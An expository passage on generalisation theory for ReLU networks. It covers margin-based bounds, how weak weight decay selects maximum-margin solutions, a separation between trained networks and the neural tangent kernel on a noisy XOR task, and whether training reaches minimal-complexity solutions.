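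Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound for ReLU networks with one output. It has the same two terms up to constants, except that the length of the shortest starting vector is subtracted from the total distance moved. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a factor logarithmic in the width when the network moves much further than that length. In the example above, where all starting vectors have length about 1 and the whole matrix moves by about 1, the second term of the lower bound nearly vanishes. So the lower bound doesn't show that the upper bound is tight in the kernel regime, where the distances are smallest.

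The experiments used two tasks with two classes each:

| | MNIST, digit 1 or 7 | CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Hidden units | 2⁶ to 2¹⁸ | 2⁶ to 2¹⁷ |
| Weights in the largest hidden layer | 268 million | 134 million |
| Longest training | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |

Lei and Xie scaled every image to length 1 and trained two-layer ReLU networks by stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.001. They stopped when the training error fell below 0.1 or at the epoch limit, and repeated each run with five random seeds. On MNIST, κ was much smaller than the path norm measured from zero, and it hardly changed with width.

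They then computed their bound, including all its constants, and compared it with earlier bounds, including those of Bartlett, Golowich, Neyshabur, Magen and their colleagues. Only the new bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The largest MNIST network has more than 20,000 weights per training image, so a bound based on the number of parameters would be useless there.

A value below 1 is a weak standard, however. The theorem bounds the gap between test and training loss, so the training loss must be added to get a guarantee for the test error. In a balanced task with two classes, random guessing has an error of 0.5, so a guarantee between 0.5 and 1 is non-vacuous by the usual definition but worse than guessing. The tasks are also easy, and stopping early with a small learning rate tends to keep the weights near their starting values, which favours this type of bound. Most importantly,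 the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. The proof compares each unit with its starting version on the same inputs, but in a deeper network the inputs to the upper layers also change during training.

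## Why weak regularisation selects the maximum-margin network

The bounds so far apply to whatever weights training produces, and they are small only if those weights have a large normalised margin. Weight decay gives one reason to expect a large margin. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the normalised margin of the weights that minimise the penalised loss approaches the largest value the architecture allows.

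### Largest margin, smallest weights

Let θ be the vector of all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network with one output, and let γ be its smallest margin on the training set. Its normalised margin is

ν(θ) = γ/‖θ‖^L

where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The maximum normalised margin γ* is the largest value of ν(θ) over all θ, for a fixed architecture and training set. A network that attains it is a maximum-margin solution.

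Since rescaling does not change ν(θ), we can rescale any network that fits the data until its smallest margin is exactly 1. Then ν(θ)‖θ‖^L = 1, so its norm is ν(θ)^(−1/L). The larger the normalised margin, the smaller the rescaled weights. Maximising the normalised margin is therefore the same problem as

minimise ‖θ‖ subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

The solution has the lowest complexity of any allowed weights. For a linear classifier, finding it is what a support vector machine does. In that case, the allowed weights form a convex set, so every local minimum is a global one. For deeper networks, the set is generally not convex.

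The maximum normalised margin γ* can be found by hand for a two-layer network with two training points, x = 0.5 with label +1 and x = −0.5 with label −1. A hidden unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight a responds to only one of the points, and adds at most 0.5|a||u| ≤ 0.25(a² + u²) to that point's margin. Summing over the units, the two margins add up to at most 0.25‖θ‖², so the smaller one is at most 0.125‖θ‖² and γ* is at most 0.125. The network [x]₊ − [−x]₊ from earlier has margins of 0.5 and squared weights that sum to 4, so it reaches this bound and γ* = 0.125. Multiplying its weights by √2 raises both margins to 1 and the sum of squares to 8, which is 1/γ*.

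### Why a weak penalty finds it

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Margin Theory of Feedforward Neural Networks*, connected this problem to ordinary training. (The final version of the paper is *Regularization Matters*.) They studied the penalised logistic loss

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ))) + λ‖θ‖^r

for any power r > 0, where r = 2 is weight decay. They proved that, as λ goes to 0, the normalised margin of the global minimiser of J tends to γ*.

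At first sight it is odd that a weaker penalty gives a better margin. But when the weights are large, the training points with the smallest margin dominate the loss, and up to factors such as n,

J(θ) ≈ exp(−ν‖θ‖^L) + λ‖θ‖^r

With two layers and weight decay, both exponents are 2. For weights pointing in a given direction, the best length satisfies ‖θ‖² = ln(ν/λ)/ν, and J is then (λ/ν)(1 + ln(ν/λ)). With λ = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1.02 × 10⁻⁴ for ν = 0.125 and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for ν = 0.1. Both directions can make the logistic loss as small as we like, but the one with the larger margin does it with smaller weights. Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as a tiebreaker. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, so points with larger margins also affect the loss, and the minimiser may have a lower smallest margin in exchange for higher margins on other points.

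The proof compares the minimiser θ_λ with a maximum-margin solution θ* of norm 1, and has three steps.

1. The norm of θ_λ grows without limit as λ goes to 0. If it stayed bounded, the outputs would too, and the loss would stay above some positive number. But the weights Mθ* with M = λ^(−1/(r+1)) have a penalty of only λ^(1/(r+1)), and both their penalty and their logistic loss go to 0. So θ_λ would not be the minimiser.
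2. Let N be the norm of θ_λ. The weights Nθ* have the same penalty, so their logistic loss can't be lower than that of θ_λ. Every training point has a margin of at least N^L γ* under Nθ*, and at least one has a margin of exactly N^L ν(θ_λ) under θ_λ. This gives ln(1 + exp(−N^L ν(θ_λ))) ≤ n ln(1 + exp(−N^L γ*)).
3. For large N, both logarithms are close to the exponentials inside them. Taking logarithms again gives, approximately, γ* − ν(θ_λ) ≤ (ln n)/N^L, and the right-hand side goes to 0.

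The margin approaches its maximum slowly as λ falls, because the norm grows only logarithmically. In the two-layer approximation with ν = 0.125, N² is about 94 at λ = 10⁻⁶ and 204 at λ = 10⁻¹², so making the penalty a million times weaker only about halves the bound on the margin's shortfall.

The theorem assumes that some network of the given architecture classifies every training point correctly, and that the network is homogeneous and continuous in its weights. ReLU networks without offsets satisfy the second condition, but many practical architectures do not. The theorem concerns the global minimum of J, which is hard to find because J is not convex. Results about training algorithms, such as those in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), typically guarantee convergence only to KKT points, which need not be optimal.

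Wei and colleagues showed that J need not be minimised exactly. If λ is small enough (polynomially small in 1/n and γ*), any weights whose J is within a factor α ≤ 2 of the minimum have a normalised margin of at least γ*/(10α^(L/r)). For two layers, weight decay and α = 2, this is γ*/20. In the worst case, the error bound is then 20 times as large as at the maximum margin, and offsetting that takes 400 times as many examples.

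The result holds for cross-entropy with many classes, and for any norm in the penalty, provided the same norm defines the normalised margin. With squared loss, the minimiser approaches the smallest-norm weights θ_fit that fit the labels exactly. Since J(θ_fit) = λ‖θ_fit‖², the minimiser has norm at most ‖θ_fit‖, and its squared error is at most λ‖θ_fit‖², which goes to 0 as λ → 0.

Rosset and colleagues proved the linear case in 2004. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the theorem to networks that learn several tasks in sequence, with a weak penalty on the distance from the weights after the previous task. As the penalty goes to zero, training on each task moves the weights to the nearest point with margins of at least 1 on that task, up to overall scale. Unlike in linear models, this process generally has no guarantee of global convergence.

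Wei and colleagues tested the original theorem on a two-layer network with one-dimensional inputs, where they could approximate γ* by brute force. As they lowered λ, the trained network's margin approached γ*. They also found that lowering the weight decay during training improved the test accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Those networks are not homogeneous, so the theorem does not explain the improvement.

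### The resulting bound and its depth factor

The Frobenius-norm bound of Golowich and colleagues has a complexity term proportional to M/γ, where M is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The squared norms add up to ‖θ‖². By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, their product is at most (‖θ‖²/L)^L, so

M ≤ ‖θ‖^L / L^(L/2) and therefore M/γ ≤ 1/(ν L^(L/2))

The remaining factor in the Frobenius bound grows like √L. Combining the two, and letting λ go to 0, gives with probability at least 1 − δ a test error of at most order

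B / (γ* L^((L−1)/2) √n)

plus a confidence term that is usually much smaller. No training point counts as a failure here, because all the margins are at least γ.

The layers of a maximum-margin solution have equal norms, because rescaling unequal layers to equal norms would shrink ‖θ‖ without changing the function, and so raise the normalised margin. Therefore M/γ equals 1/(γ* L^(L/2)) at such a solution. By the same rescaling argument, no network of this architecture that fits the data has a smaller M/γ, so weak weight decay selects the network with the smallest Frobenius bound.

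The factor L^((L−1)/2) in the denominator is about 31,600 for ten layers, but it only offsets the effect of dividing by ‖θ‖^L, which also depends on depth. A network with ‖θ‖ = 1 has M ≤ L^(−L/2), and its output is at most MB, so γ* is at most B/L^(L/2), or B/100,000 for ten layers. Substituting this into the bound leaves at least √(L/n), which grows with depth.

Adding a layer can make the bound worse, as with the identity layers mentioned earlier. Whether a deeper network has a better bound depends on whether it can separate the data with smaller layer norms, which the theorem doesn't establish.

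### Why width cannot worsen the bound

Adding a hidden unit with all its weights zero changes neither the function nor the norm. The wider architecture therefore contains every network of the narrower one at the same norm, so its maximum margin is at least as large. Since B, L and n have not changed, widening the network can't worsen the bound on the test error.

In a two-layer network trained on n examples, the maximum margin stops growing once there are n + 1 hidden units. Each unit contributes a list of n outputs, one per example. After rescaling, the network's outputs are a weighted average of such lists, and by Carathéodory's theorem any weighted average of lists of n numbers is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them.

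At this point the network is equivalent to a linear classifier with one feature [u·x]₊ for every possible direction u. Wei and colleagues showed that γ* is half the largest margin such a classifier can reach when the absolute values of its weights sum to 1. In the two-point example, the features [x]₊ and [−x]₊ with weights 0.5 and −0.5 give a margin of 0.25, which is twice the γ* of 0.125.

Adding features to a linear model also never lowers its maximum margin, because the new weights can be zero. But new features make the inputs longer, and the linear bound is proportional to B/γ. If inputs of length 1 gain 99 irrelevant coordinates, each +1 or −1, their length becomes 10. If the margin hardly changes, the bound becomes ten times as large, and offsetting that takes 100 times as many examples. Widening a network does not change its inputs, and the norm bound already covers any number of units.

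However, the theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the true error may rise with width even as the bound falls. The bound also cannot explain any improvement in two-layer networks beyond n + 1 units, where the margin is constant.

Wei and colleagues also ran experiments on the effect of width. They trained two-layer networks with 16 to 1,024 hidden units on synthetic 20-dimensional inputs, labelled by a fixed network with ten hidden units. On MNIST they used 64 to 32,768 units. In both experiments, the normalised margin tended to rise with width and the test error tended to fall. The MNIST results are noisy, with only one run per width, and neither experiment shows that the larger margin caused the lower error.

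### Sine and ReLU networks on modular addition

Margin bounds can also be used to compare activation functions. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies a task with periodic structure. The input consists of k integers between 0 and p − 1, and the correct class is the remainder when their sum S is divided by p. The network receives only the count of each integer. It has two layers, with weight matrices W_1 and W_2, and its activation function is either the sine or the ReLU.

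A sine network needs only two hidden units, which compute sin(2πS/p) and cos(2πS/p). Both repeat whenever S increases by p. The output weights combine them into the score cos(2π(S − q)/p) for each class q, which is largest for the correct class. The margin is small, about 0.002 for p = 97, because neighbouring classes get nearly equal scores.

With 2p hidden units, the network can average such scores over p different frequencies. The correct class then gets a score of 1 and every other class gets 0, while the absolute values of the output weights for each class sum to at most √2. Huang and Li divide the margin by the largest such sum. They ignore the size of W_1 because the inputs are whole numbers, so adding 2π to any entry of W_1 doesn't change the network's output.

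They proved the following, where the error bounds leave out constants and logarithms:

| | Sine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Width needed to be exact for sums of k numbers | 2 | at least (k − p)/(p + 2) |
| One network exact for all k | yes, with two units and offsets | no, without offsets |
| Margin bound on the test error | p/√n | p · k^(1.5k+2.5) · 6.34^k · √(k/n) |

The limit on width comes from counting kinks. As we change zeros in the input to ones, one at a time, the correct class changes at every step, but each ReLU contributes only one kink along the way. The impossibility result follows from homogeneity. An input of k₁ ones and an input of k₂ ones differ only by a positive factor, so a ReLU network without offsets puts them in the same class, which is wrong for at least one of them if k₁ and k₂ leave different remainders.

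The error bounds apply to networks that fit all the training data with a sufficiently large normalised margin. For sine networks, this margin must stay above a constant. The ReLU bound also requires a very wide network. For k = 3, the ReLU bound is about a million times larger than the sine bound, so it needs about 10¹² times as many examples to give the same guarantee. This doesn't prove that ReLU networks need more data, because Huang and Li obtained the ReLU margin from an explicit construction and attribute the exponential factor to their proof. The ReLU networks they trained had much larger margins than the construction, at smaller widths.

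For sine networks of constant width, counting parameters gives a better bound than the margin does. The parameter-counting bound requires about p examples, while the margin bound requires on the order of p² at any width. Huang and Li also proved that any learner that treats the class labels as interchangeable needs on the order of p examples, since it can't guess the labels of remainders it has never seen.

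In Huang and Li's experiments, sine networks generalised better than ReLU networks of the same width. As they increased the weight decay through a moderate range, normalised margins and test accuracy rose together for both activations. In the AlexNet experiment, by contrast, weight decay had no visible effect on the margins. Too much weight decay lowered both training and test accuracy in Huang and Li's networks. They measured the margin that 99.5% of the training points exceed, because a few outliers often determine the smallest margin.

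## A classification task that needs d examples for a network and d² for its kernel

Weak weight decay selects the network with the largest normalised margin, and the Frobenius-norm bound gives a stronger guarantee on new data when the margin is larger. Wei and colleagues combined these two facts to construct a task with d-dimensional inputs on which a two-layer ReLU network with weak weight decay provably needs on the order of d examples, while the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of the same architecture needs on the order of d². For d = 1,000, that is a thousand examples against a million, up to constants.

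### The task

Only the first two coordinates of an input carry information about its label. They take one of four pairs of values, each with probability 1/4:

| x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

The other d − 2 coordinates are noise, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Every input therefore has length √(d − 1), and there are 2^d possible inputs.

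No line separates the two classes. The origin is the midpoint of the two positive points and also of the two negative points. Any linear function, with or without an offset, therefore has the same average over both pairs and can't be positive on one pair and negative on the other. For every setting of the noise bits, a linear classifier gets at least one of the four points wrong, so its error is at least 25%.

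The label is the quadratic function x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Both factors are always 1 or −1, so their product is the XOR function written with signs instead of bits. Ji and Telgarsky (2019) call the task the noisy 2-XOR distribution in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*.

### Four hidden units and a margin of 1/8

A network with four hidden units solves the task:

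f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [−x₁]₊ − [x₂]₊ − [−x₂]₊ = |x₁| − |x₂|

The output equals the label on every input, so every margin is 1. Each of the four hidden units has an incoming weight vector of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, so the squared weights add up to 8 and the normalised margin is 1/8. The weights on the noise coordinates are all zero, so this margin does not depend on d. The maximum normalised margin γ* is therefore at least 1/8 for any training set and any network with at least four hidden units.

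On the whole distribution, no two-layer ReLU network of any width has a larger one. To see this, average y f(x) over all inputs. Let a hidden unit have incoming weights u and outgoing weight a, and let v be the part of u·x that comes from the noise bits. Since v is equally likely to be positive or negative, the unit adds

(a/4) × average of ( max(|u₁|, |v|) − max(|u₂|, |v|) )

to the average margin. The difference in brackets is never larger in size than the length of u, so the unit adds at most |a|‖u‖/4, which is at most (a² + ‖u‖²)/8. Summing over the units gives an average margin of at most ‖θ‖²/8, and the smallest margin can't exceed the average. Weights on the noise coordinates increase the norm without increasing this average. On a small training set they can still raise the margin, because the network can use noise bits that happen to agree with the labels.

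The rest of the result for the network follows from the bound in the previous section, with L = 2, B = √(d − 1) and γ* ≥ 1/8. The test error is at most of order √(d/n), so order d/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε at any width. If the penalty λ is only polynomially small in n, the normalised margin is still at least 1/80, which changes only the constant in the bound.

The printed theorem gives O(d²) as the number of examples the network needs, both in the conference version and in the 2020 revision. This is a misprint for O(d). The bound √(d/n) in the same theorem implies O(d), the abstract has O(d), and the theorem ends with a gap of a factor of d between network and kernel, which is inconsistent with O(d²).

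The constant in front of d is large. For two layers, plain peeling gives a complexity term of 4MB/(γ√n), where M is the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The four-unit network has M = 2 × 2 = 4 and γ = 1, so the term is 16√((d − 1)/n), which falls to 0.1 only when n reaches 25,600(d − 1). For d = 20 that is about 486,000 examples, nearly half of the 2²⁰ possible inputs. The guarantee becomes interesting only when d is much larger, because the number of possible inputs grows far faster with d than the number of examples required.

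### Why a small kernel margin proves nothing

The NTK has a smaller margin on this task than the network does. If we rescale the inputs to length 1, the four-unit network has a normalised margin of 1/(8√(d − 1)), whereas the kernel margin that Ji and Telgarsky derived is of order 1/d. The number of examples in a margin bound grows like the inverse square of the margin, so the bounds require on the order of d examples for the network and d² for the kernel.

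That comparison does not show that the kernel does worse, because a margin bound is only an upper bound on the error. A small margin gives a weak guarantee, but the actual error can still be low. To prove a separation, Wei and colleagues needed a lower bound on the kernel's error.

Ji and Telgarsky used the margin calculation to prove that d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for the kernel, so the lower bound of d² is nearly exact. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) uses the same task as a test case for networks trained near the kernel regime. Its bound for this task is of order d²/n, which falls faster as n grows than the square-root rate of the margin bounds but still requires more than d² examples.

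### The lower bound for the kernel

A kernel predictor has the form f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢ K(xᵢ, x). Wei and colleagues proved that if n is at most a constant times d², then with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵ over the draw of the training set, every choice of the weights βᵢ gives an error above some fixed constant. A different loss function, a ridge penalty or early stopping can't help, because they only change the βᵢ, and the bound holds even for weights chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

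The kernel here already averages over infinitely many random hidden units, so adding width would not help either. The theorem of Wei and colleagues gives a lower bound on the number of examples the kernel needs. A 2019 result by Yehudai and Shamir instead gives a lower bound on the number of random features, showing that approximating a single ReLU unit in squared loss takes exponentially many random ReLU features.

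The kernel fails because it treats all directions alike. All inputs have the same length, so K(x, x′) depends only on the inner product x·x′. The signal coordinates contribute −1, 0 or 1 to this inner product, and the noise bits contribute a term that is typically about √d in size.

The proof makes this precise by considering four test inputs together: (1, 0, z), (−1, 0, z), (0, 1, z) and (0, −1, z), where z is one setting of the noise bits. Take a training input with noise bits zᵢ whose signal is in x₁. Its inner products with the first two test inputs are zᵢ·z + 1 and zᵢ·z − 1, in some order. Adding the two kernel similarities cancels the first-order effects of +1 and −1, and the signal changes the sum only by an amount of order 1/d.

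Let p(z) be the prediction computed from the noise bits alone, which means replacing each inner product with zᵢ·z, and let S be the sum of the absolute values |βᵢ|. Then, for some constant c₁ and almost every z,

f(1, 0, z) + f(−1, 0, z) is within c₁S/d of 2p(z)

f(0, 1, z) + f(0, −1, z) is within c₁S/d of 2p(z)

If all four predictions are right, the first sum is positive and the second is negative. But when 2|p(z)| exceeds c₁S/d, both sums have the sign of p(z), so the predictor gets at least one of the four inputs wrong.

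It remains to show that |p(z)| is usually this large, whatever the βᵢ are. Wei and colleagues approximate the kernel by a degree-four polynomial in zᵢ·z. Its coefficients are all nonnegative, so they can bound the average of p(z)² from below using only the quadratic part. That part is a sum over about d²/2 pairs of noise coordinates, where each product z_j z_l has a coefficient that depends on the training inputs and the βᵢ. If n is below a small enough constant times d², no choice of βᵢ makes all these coefficients small, and the typical size of p(z) is at least a constant c₂ times √(Σᵢ βᵢ²). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at least c₂S/√n.

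So the noise contributes at least c₂S/√n and the signal at most c₁S/d. The noise is larger as long as √n is below a constant times d, so the threshold for n is of order d². When there are more training examples than pairs of noise coordinates, some choice of βᵢ cancels the quadratic noise completely, and the argument no longer applies.

Suppose d = 101, so that every input has length 10, and the kernel is the part of the NTK that comes from the first layer's weights, K(x, x′) = x·x′(1 − φ/π), where φ is the angle between the inputs. A signal in x₁ raises the sum of a training input's similarities to (1, 0, z) and (−1, 0, z) by about 2/(100π) = 0.0064. The quadratic effect of the noise bits on the same sum fluctuates by about 0.9. (Their linear effect is larger, but it involves only 99 coordinates, so the βᵢ can cancel it.) With weights of equal size, the signal grows in proportion to n and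 the noise roughly in proportion to √n, so the signal matches the noise only after about 80,000 examples, or 8d².

A few extreme settings of z might still account for the large average size of p(z). A lemma by Bonami rules this out for low-degree polynomials of random bits. For degree four, the average of p(z)⁴ is at most 9⁴ times the square of the average of p(z)². So |p(z)| is at least three quarters of its root-mean-square value with probability at least (1 − 9/16)²/9⁴, or about 3 in 100,000.

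The proof guarantees that the kernel's error is at least a quarter of that, about 7 in a million. This bound does not shrink as d grows, which is all the theorem requires, but it is far below the 50% error of random guessing. With this constant and the one for the network, the guarantees show a gap between the network and the kernel only when d is in the trillions. The theorem establishes how the required numbers of examples grow with d, but not the size of the gap at any realistic d.

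The same distribution also separates the two methods in regression, with the squared error capped at 1. The four-unit network fits the labels exactly, so the smallest-norm network that fits them has squared weights that sum to at most 8. The lower bound for the kernel also holds in this setting.

### Simulations

Wei and colleagues did not simulate this task. Their experiments use 20-dimensional inputs labelled by a small random network, which is a milder setting.

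The first experiment isolates the effect of weight decay. Wei and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200 examples labelled by a network with ten hidden units. They trained for 20,000 steps, once with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴ and once with λ = 0, starting both runs from the same large random weights. They repeated this 20 times. Both networks quickly fitted the training data, the unregularised one within about 50 steps. The regularised network ended with a larger normalised margin and a higher test accuracy.

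They also counted how often a hidden unit switched between active and inactive on a training example during training. Switches were rare without weight decay, so the network stayed in the kernel regime, and they became more common when weight decay was added. This fits the theory well, but the large starting weights favour the kernel regime, so the experiment shows less about networks with the smaller starting weights that practitioners use.

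A second experiment compares networks with a kernel method as the training set grows. This time a random ReLU network with six hidden units generated the labels, the trained network had one hidden unit per training example, and λ was 10⁻⁸. Averaged over 100 trials per setting, the networks clearly outperformed the kernel for larger n in both classification and regression. The kernel used only the features [u·x]₊ and omitted those from the first layer's weights, so it was not the full NTK. The labels also favoured the trained networks, which can learn individual ReLU units like those that generated them.

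In the width experiments described in the previous section, the averages for the synthetic data include only the trials in which training reached zero error. Every trial did so at 128 or more hidden units, but some did not at smaller widths.

### How far the separation reaches

The theorem concerns one distribution and one family of kernels, the NTKs of two-layer ReLU networks with any relative scale of the two layers' starting weights. Other kernels can solve the task easily, such as the one with the single feature |x₁| − |x₂|, which needs only one example to get the sign right. Choosing that kernel requires knowing in advance which coordinates matter, so a lower bound against every kernel needs a whole family of tasks, as in the separations discussed later. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) notes that earlier separations, including this one, assume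 a specific input distribution, and proves one that holds for every distribution on its input domain.

A method that looks for zeros needs even fewer examples than the network. Noise bits are never zero, so two examples with opposite labels are enough to reveal the two signal coordinates. The order-d figure is for a general-purpose method that doesn't use this fact.

The network result also requires explicit weight decay, and it concerns the global minimum of the penalised loss. Wei and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent gets close to that minimum when the network is infinitely wide. The next section discusses whether training finds it in general. Learning XOR from about d examples does not require weight decay, however. According to *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024), Glasgow proved in 2023 that stochastic gradient descent can do so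 with a ReLU network whose width grows only polylogarithmically with d.

### A kernel method that adapts its features

The NTK fails on XOR because its features are fixed, but adapting a kernel's features to the data does not always close the gap with neural networks. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) uses the training data to find the input directions along which the target changes most, and stretches the inputs along those directions before applying the kernel. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) constructs a regression task on which the number of examples RFM needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, while polynomially many are enough for a two-layer ReLU network of limited norm.

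The data in this task come from k equally likely clusters. Each input has 2k coordinates. The first k mark the input's cluster, with a 1 in that cluster's position and 0 elsewhere, and the other k, z₁, …, z_k, are independent standard normal variables. In cluster c the target is g(z_c), where g is a fixed, non-constant function with bounded values and slope, such as the sine. Each cluster therefore has its own relevant direction, and no small set of directions is enough to determine the target in all of them.

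A ReLU network can handle each cluster with its own hidden units. Write e_c for the marker of cluster c and consider the pair

[z_c − t·e_c]₊ − [z_c − (t + 1)·e_c]₊

In cluster c the marker is 1, and the pair forms a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as z_c goes from t to t + 1. In any other cluster the marker is 0, so both terms equal [z_c]₊ and cancel. Sums of such ramps approximate g as closely as we like, and the total norm grows only slightly faster than k.

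Abedsoltan and colleagues combined this construction with a path-norm bound like the one described earlier. They considered the network with the smallest squared training error among those whose summed squared weights stay below a limit. With k⁷ examples and a width and norm limit of order k^(9/8), its expected error goes to zero as k grows. Even for 16 clusters, k⁷ is about 268 million examples, but the power 7 is an artefact of the proof, which gives an estimation error of order k^(−1/4).

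The lower bound holds even if RFM is given the true average gradient outer product, the matrix of important directions. In cluster c the target changes only along z_c, so averaging over the clusters weights the directions z₁, …, z_k equally and gives the markers no weight. With this matrix alone, RFM can't determine which z_c matters for a given input, and its error stays at or above (1 − 1/k) times the variance of g, however many examples it has. RFM can also add a multiple of the identity to the matrix, which restores the markers, but the kernel still treats all directions among the z coordinates alike.

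The rest of the argument extends the counting of pairs in the XOR proof to higher degrees. The degree-r part of the target lies in a space whose dimension grows like k^r, and with n training points the kernel can capture at most a fraction of about n/k^r of that part. The XOR label has degree two, so about d² examples are enough there. But g is bounded and not constant, so it is not a polynomial and has parts of arbitrarily high degree. For any fixed A, a kernel trained on k^A examples misses every part of degree above A, and its error does not go to zero.

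The remaining error depends on g. For the sine, the part of degree r (for odd r) has squared size 1/(e·r!), which shrinks very quickly as r grows. The table shows the share of the target's variance that the theorem proves the kernel methods miss as k grows.

| Number of examples | Share of the variance missed, for g = sine |
|---|---|
| k² | 14.9% |
| k³ | 0.7% |
| k⁵ | 0.02% |
| k⁷ | 0.0002% |

The network's guarantee is for k⁷ examples, and at that sample size the proven disadvantage of RFM on this target is negligible. The share falls more slowly when g has a kink. The theorem shows that one method's error goes to zero and the other's does not, but it does not show that the difference is large at any given sample size. It also covers only RFM with the true matrix. Random errors in a matrix estimated from data would break the symmetry that the proof relies on, and Abedsoltan and colleagues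 say that their theorem does not imply a result for that case.

The experiments are better evidence of a practical difference. Abedsoltan and colleagues used 40-dimensional inputs, between 1 and 50 clusters, 20,000 to 500,000 training examples and networks with 4,096 hidden units. With one or two clusters, RFM did about as well as the networks and much better than a kernel with fixed features. As the number of clusters grew, RFM's advantage over the fixed kernel shrank, and the networks outperformed both.

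However, the kernel method RFM outperformed the networks when Abedsoltan and colleagues gave it each input's cluster label and fitted a separate predictor for each cluster. The networks came close without any cluster labels. Abedsoltan and colleagues also extracted clusters from a trained network's hidden units and fitted RFM within each of them. This consistently improved on ordinary RFM and came close to the version with true labels. Ordinary RFM's weakness is therefore that it uses a single set of directions for all inputs.

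The trained networks contain units of the kind used in the construction. With 50 clusters, about 22% of the active ReLU units had weights almost entirely in the directions of a single cluster, compared with almost none when the weight directions were random. Nearly all of these units responded mainly to inputs from their own cluster. For a related task with overlapping clusters, Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that units align with single clusters early in training if the starting weights are small enough and the training data are unlimited. Their theorem does not show that the network then reaches a low error. The guarantee for k⁷ examples applies to the exact minimiser under a norm limit, which gradient descent may not find.

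## Whether training finds the minimal-complexity solution

The guarantee for the network in the XOR task holds for the weights that minimise the penalised loss, so it helps to explain a trained network only if training reaches the minimal-complexity solution or comes close. Wei and colleagues showed that a penalised loss within a factor of two of the minimum is close enough. The number of examples in the bound grows like the inverse square of the normalised margin. In the XOR task, a margin √d times smaller than the maximum would therefore raise the network's guarantee from order d examples to order d², and its proven advantage over the kernel would disappear.

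### A search that missed the small-norm network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, wrote that for most practical applications it is unclear how stochastic gradient descent could find minimal-complexity solutions efficiently. They also gave a simple task on which it apparently does not.

Each input has d coordinates, each randomly set to 1/√d or −1/√d, so its length is 1. The label is the product of the signs of six of the coordinates, a larger version of XOR. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. Half of its output weights are 1/√m and half are −1/√m, and training changes only the hidden weights W.

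A network of small norm can solve this task. Allen-Zhu and Li trained 200 units on the six relevant coordinates alone and then set the weights on all other coordinates to zero. To widen the network, they copied each unit and shrank the copies, which leaves both the function and the norm unchanged. One such network has a Frobenius norm of about 9.7√d and a mean squared error of at most 0.12. With a norm of 13.8√d, the error falls to 0.011, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero.

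Networks with norm at most ‖W‖_F have Rademacher complexity at most 2‖W‖_F/√n. Since the norm grows like √d, on the order of d examples would be enough if training fitted the data with a solution of comparable norm. Allen-Zhu and Li searched for such a solution by varying the width, learning rate and weight decay, starting from random weights each time.

| | d = 40, n = 5,000 | d = 100, n = 50,000 |
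|---|---|---|
| Widths searched | 200 to 100,000 | 200 to 50,000 |
| Lowest test error from training | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Test error of a hand-built network | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Norm of that network, 9.7√d | 61 | 97 |
| Complexity bound for that norm | 1.7 | 0.87 |

No run combined a small training error with a norm comparable to the hand-built one, although both training sets had more than d² examples.

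The last row of the table weakens part of the objection. Even with the hand-built solution's norm, the complexity bound is too large to guarantee a low error at these sample sizes, so the high test errors do not contradict the theory. But the failure to find a small norm does count against the premise that training finds the minimal-complexity solution, because it shows that a broad search over ordinary training settings can miss a small-norm solution that fits the data.

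The task is also unusually hard for gradient descent. The product of six random signs is uncorrelated with every function of five or fewer of them, so a network gains nothing by finding only some of the relevant coordinates. For XOR, which involves only two coordinates, Glasgow proved that gradient descent succeeds with about d examples. The output weights, fixed at scale 1/√m, may also have made the search harder, because wide networks tend to behave like kernels at that scale. The experiment therefore shows that the premise doesn't hold in general, but not which tasks satisfy it.

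### Infinitely wide networks with weight decay

Wei and colleagues partly answered whether training with weight decay finds the minimal-complexity solution. They showed that noisy gradient descent reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss if the network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer.

Infinite width helps because it makes the problem convex. We can describe an infinitely wide two-layer network by a distribution ρ over the weights (a, u) of its hidden units. Its output is the average of a[u·x]₊ over ρ. This output and the weight-decay penalty are both linear in ρ, and the logistic loss is convex in the output, so the whole objective is convex in ρ. Averaging two distributions averages the outputs of their networks, so the loss is at most the average of their losses, whereas averaging the weights of two good ordinary networks can produce a bad one.

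Convexity in ρ isn't enough on its own, because gradient descent can't choose ρ freely. It moves each hidden unit a little at a time, and there may be no units near the direction that would lower the loss. Wei and colleagues solved this by continuously replacing a tiny fraction σ of the units with new ones drawn uniformly from a sphere. Whenever ρ is not optimal, either the ordinary movement of the units lowers the loss quickly, or adding units in some direction would lower it. In the second case, the replacement ensures that a few units already point near that direction. A unit's contribution is quadratic in its weights, so its gradient is proportional to its size, and these few units grow exponentially until they lower the loss.

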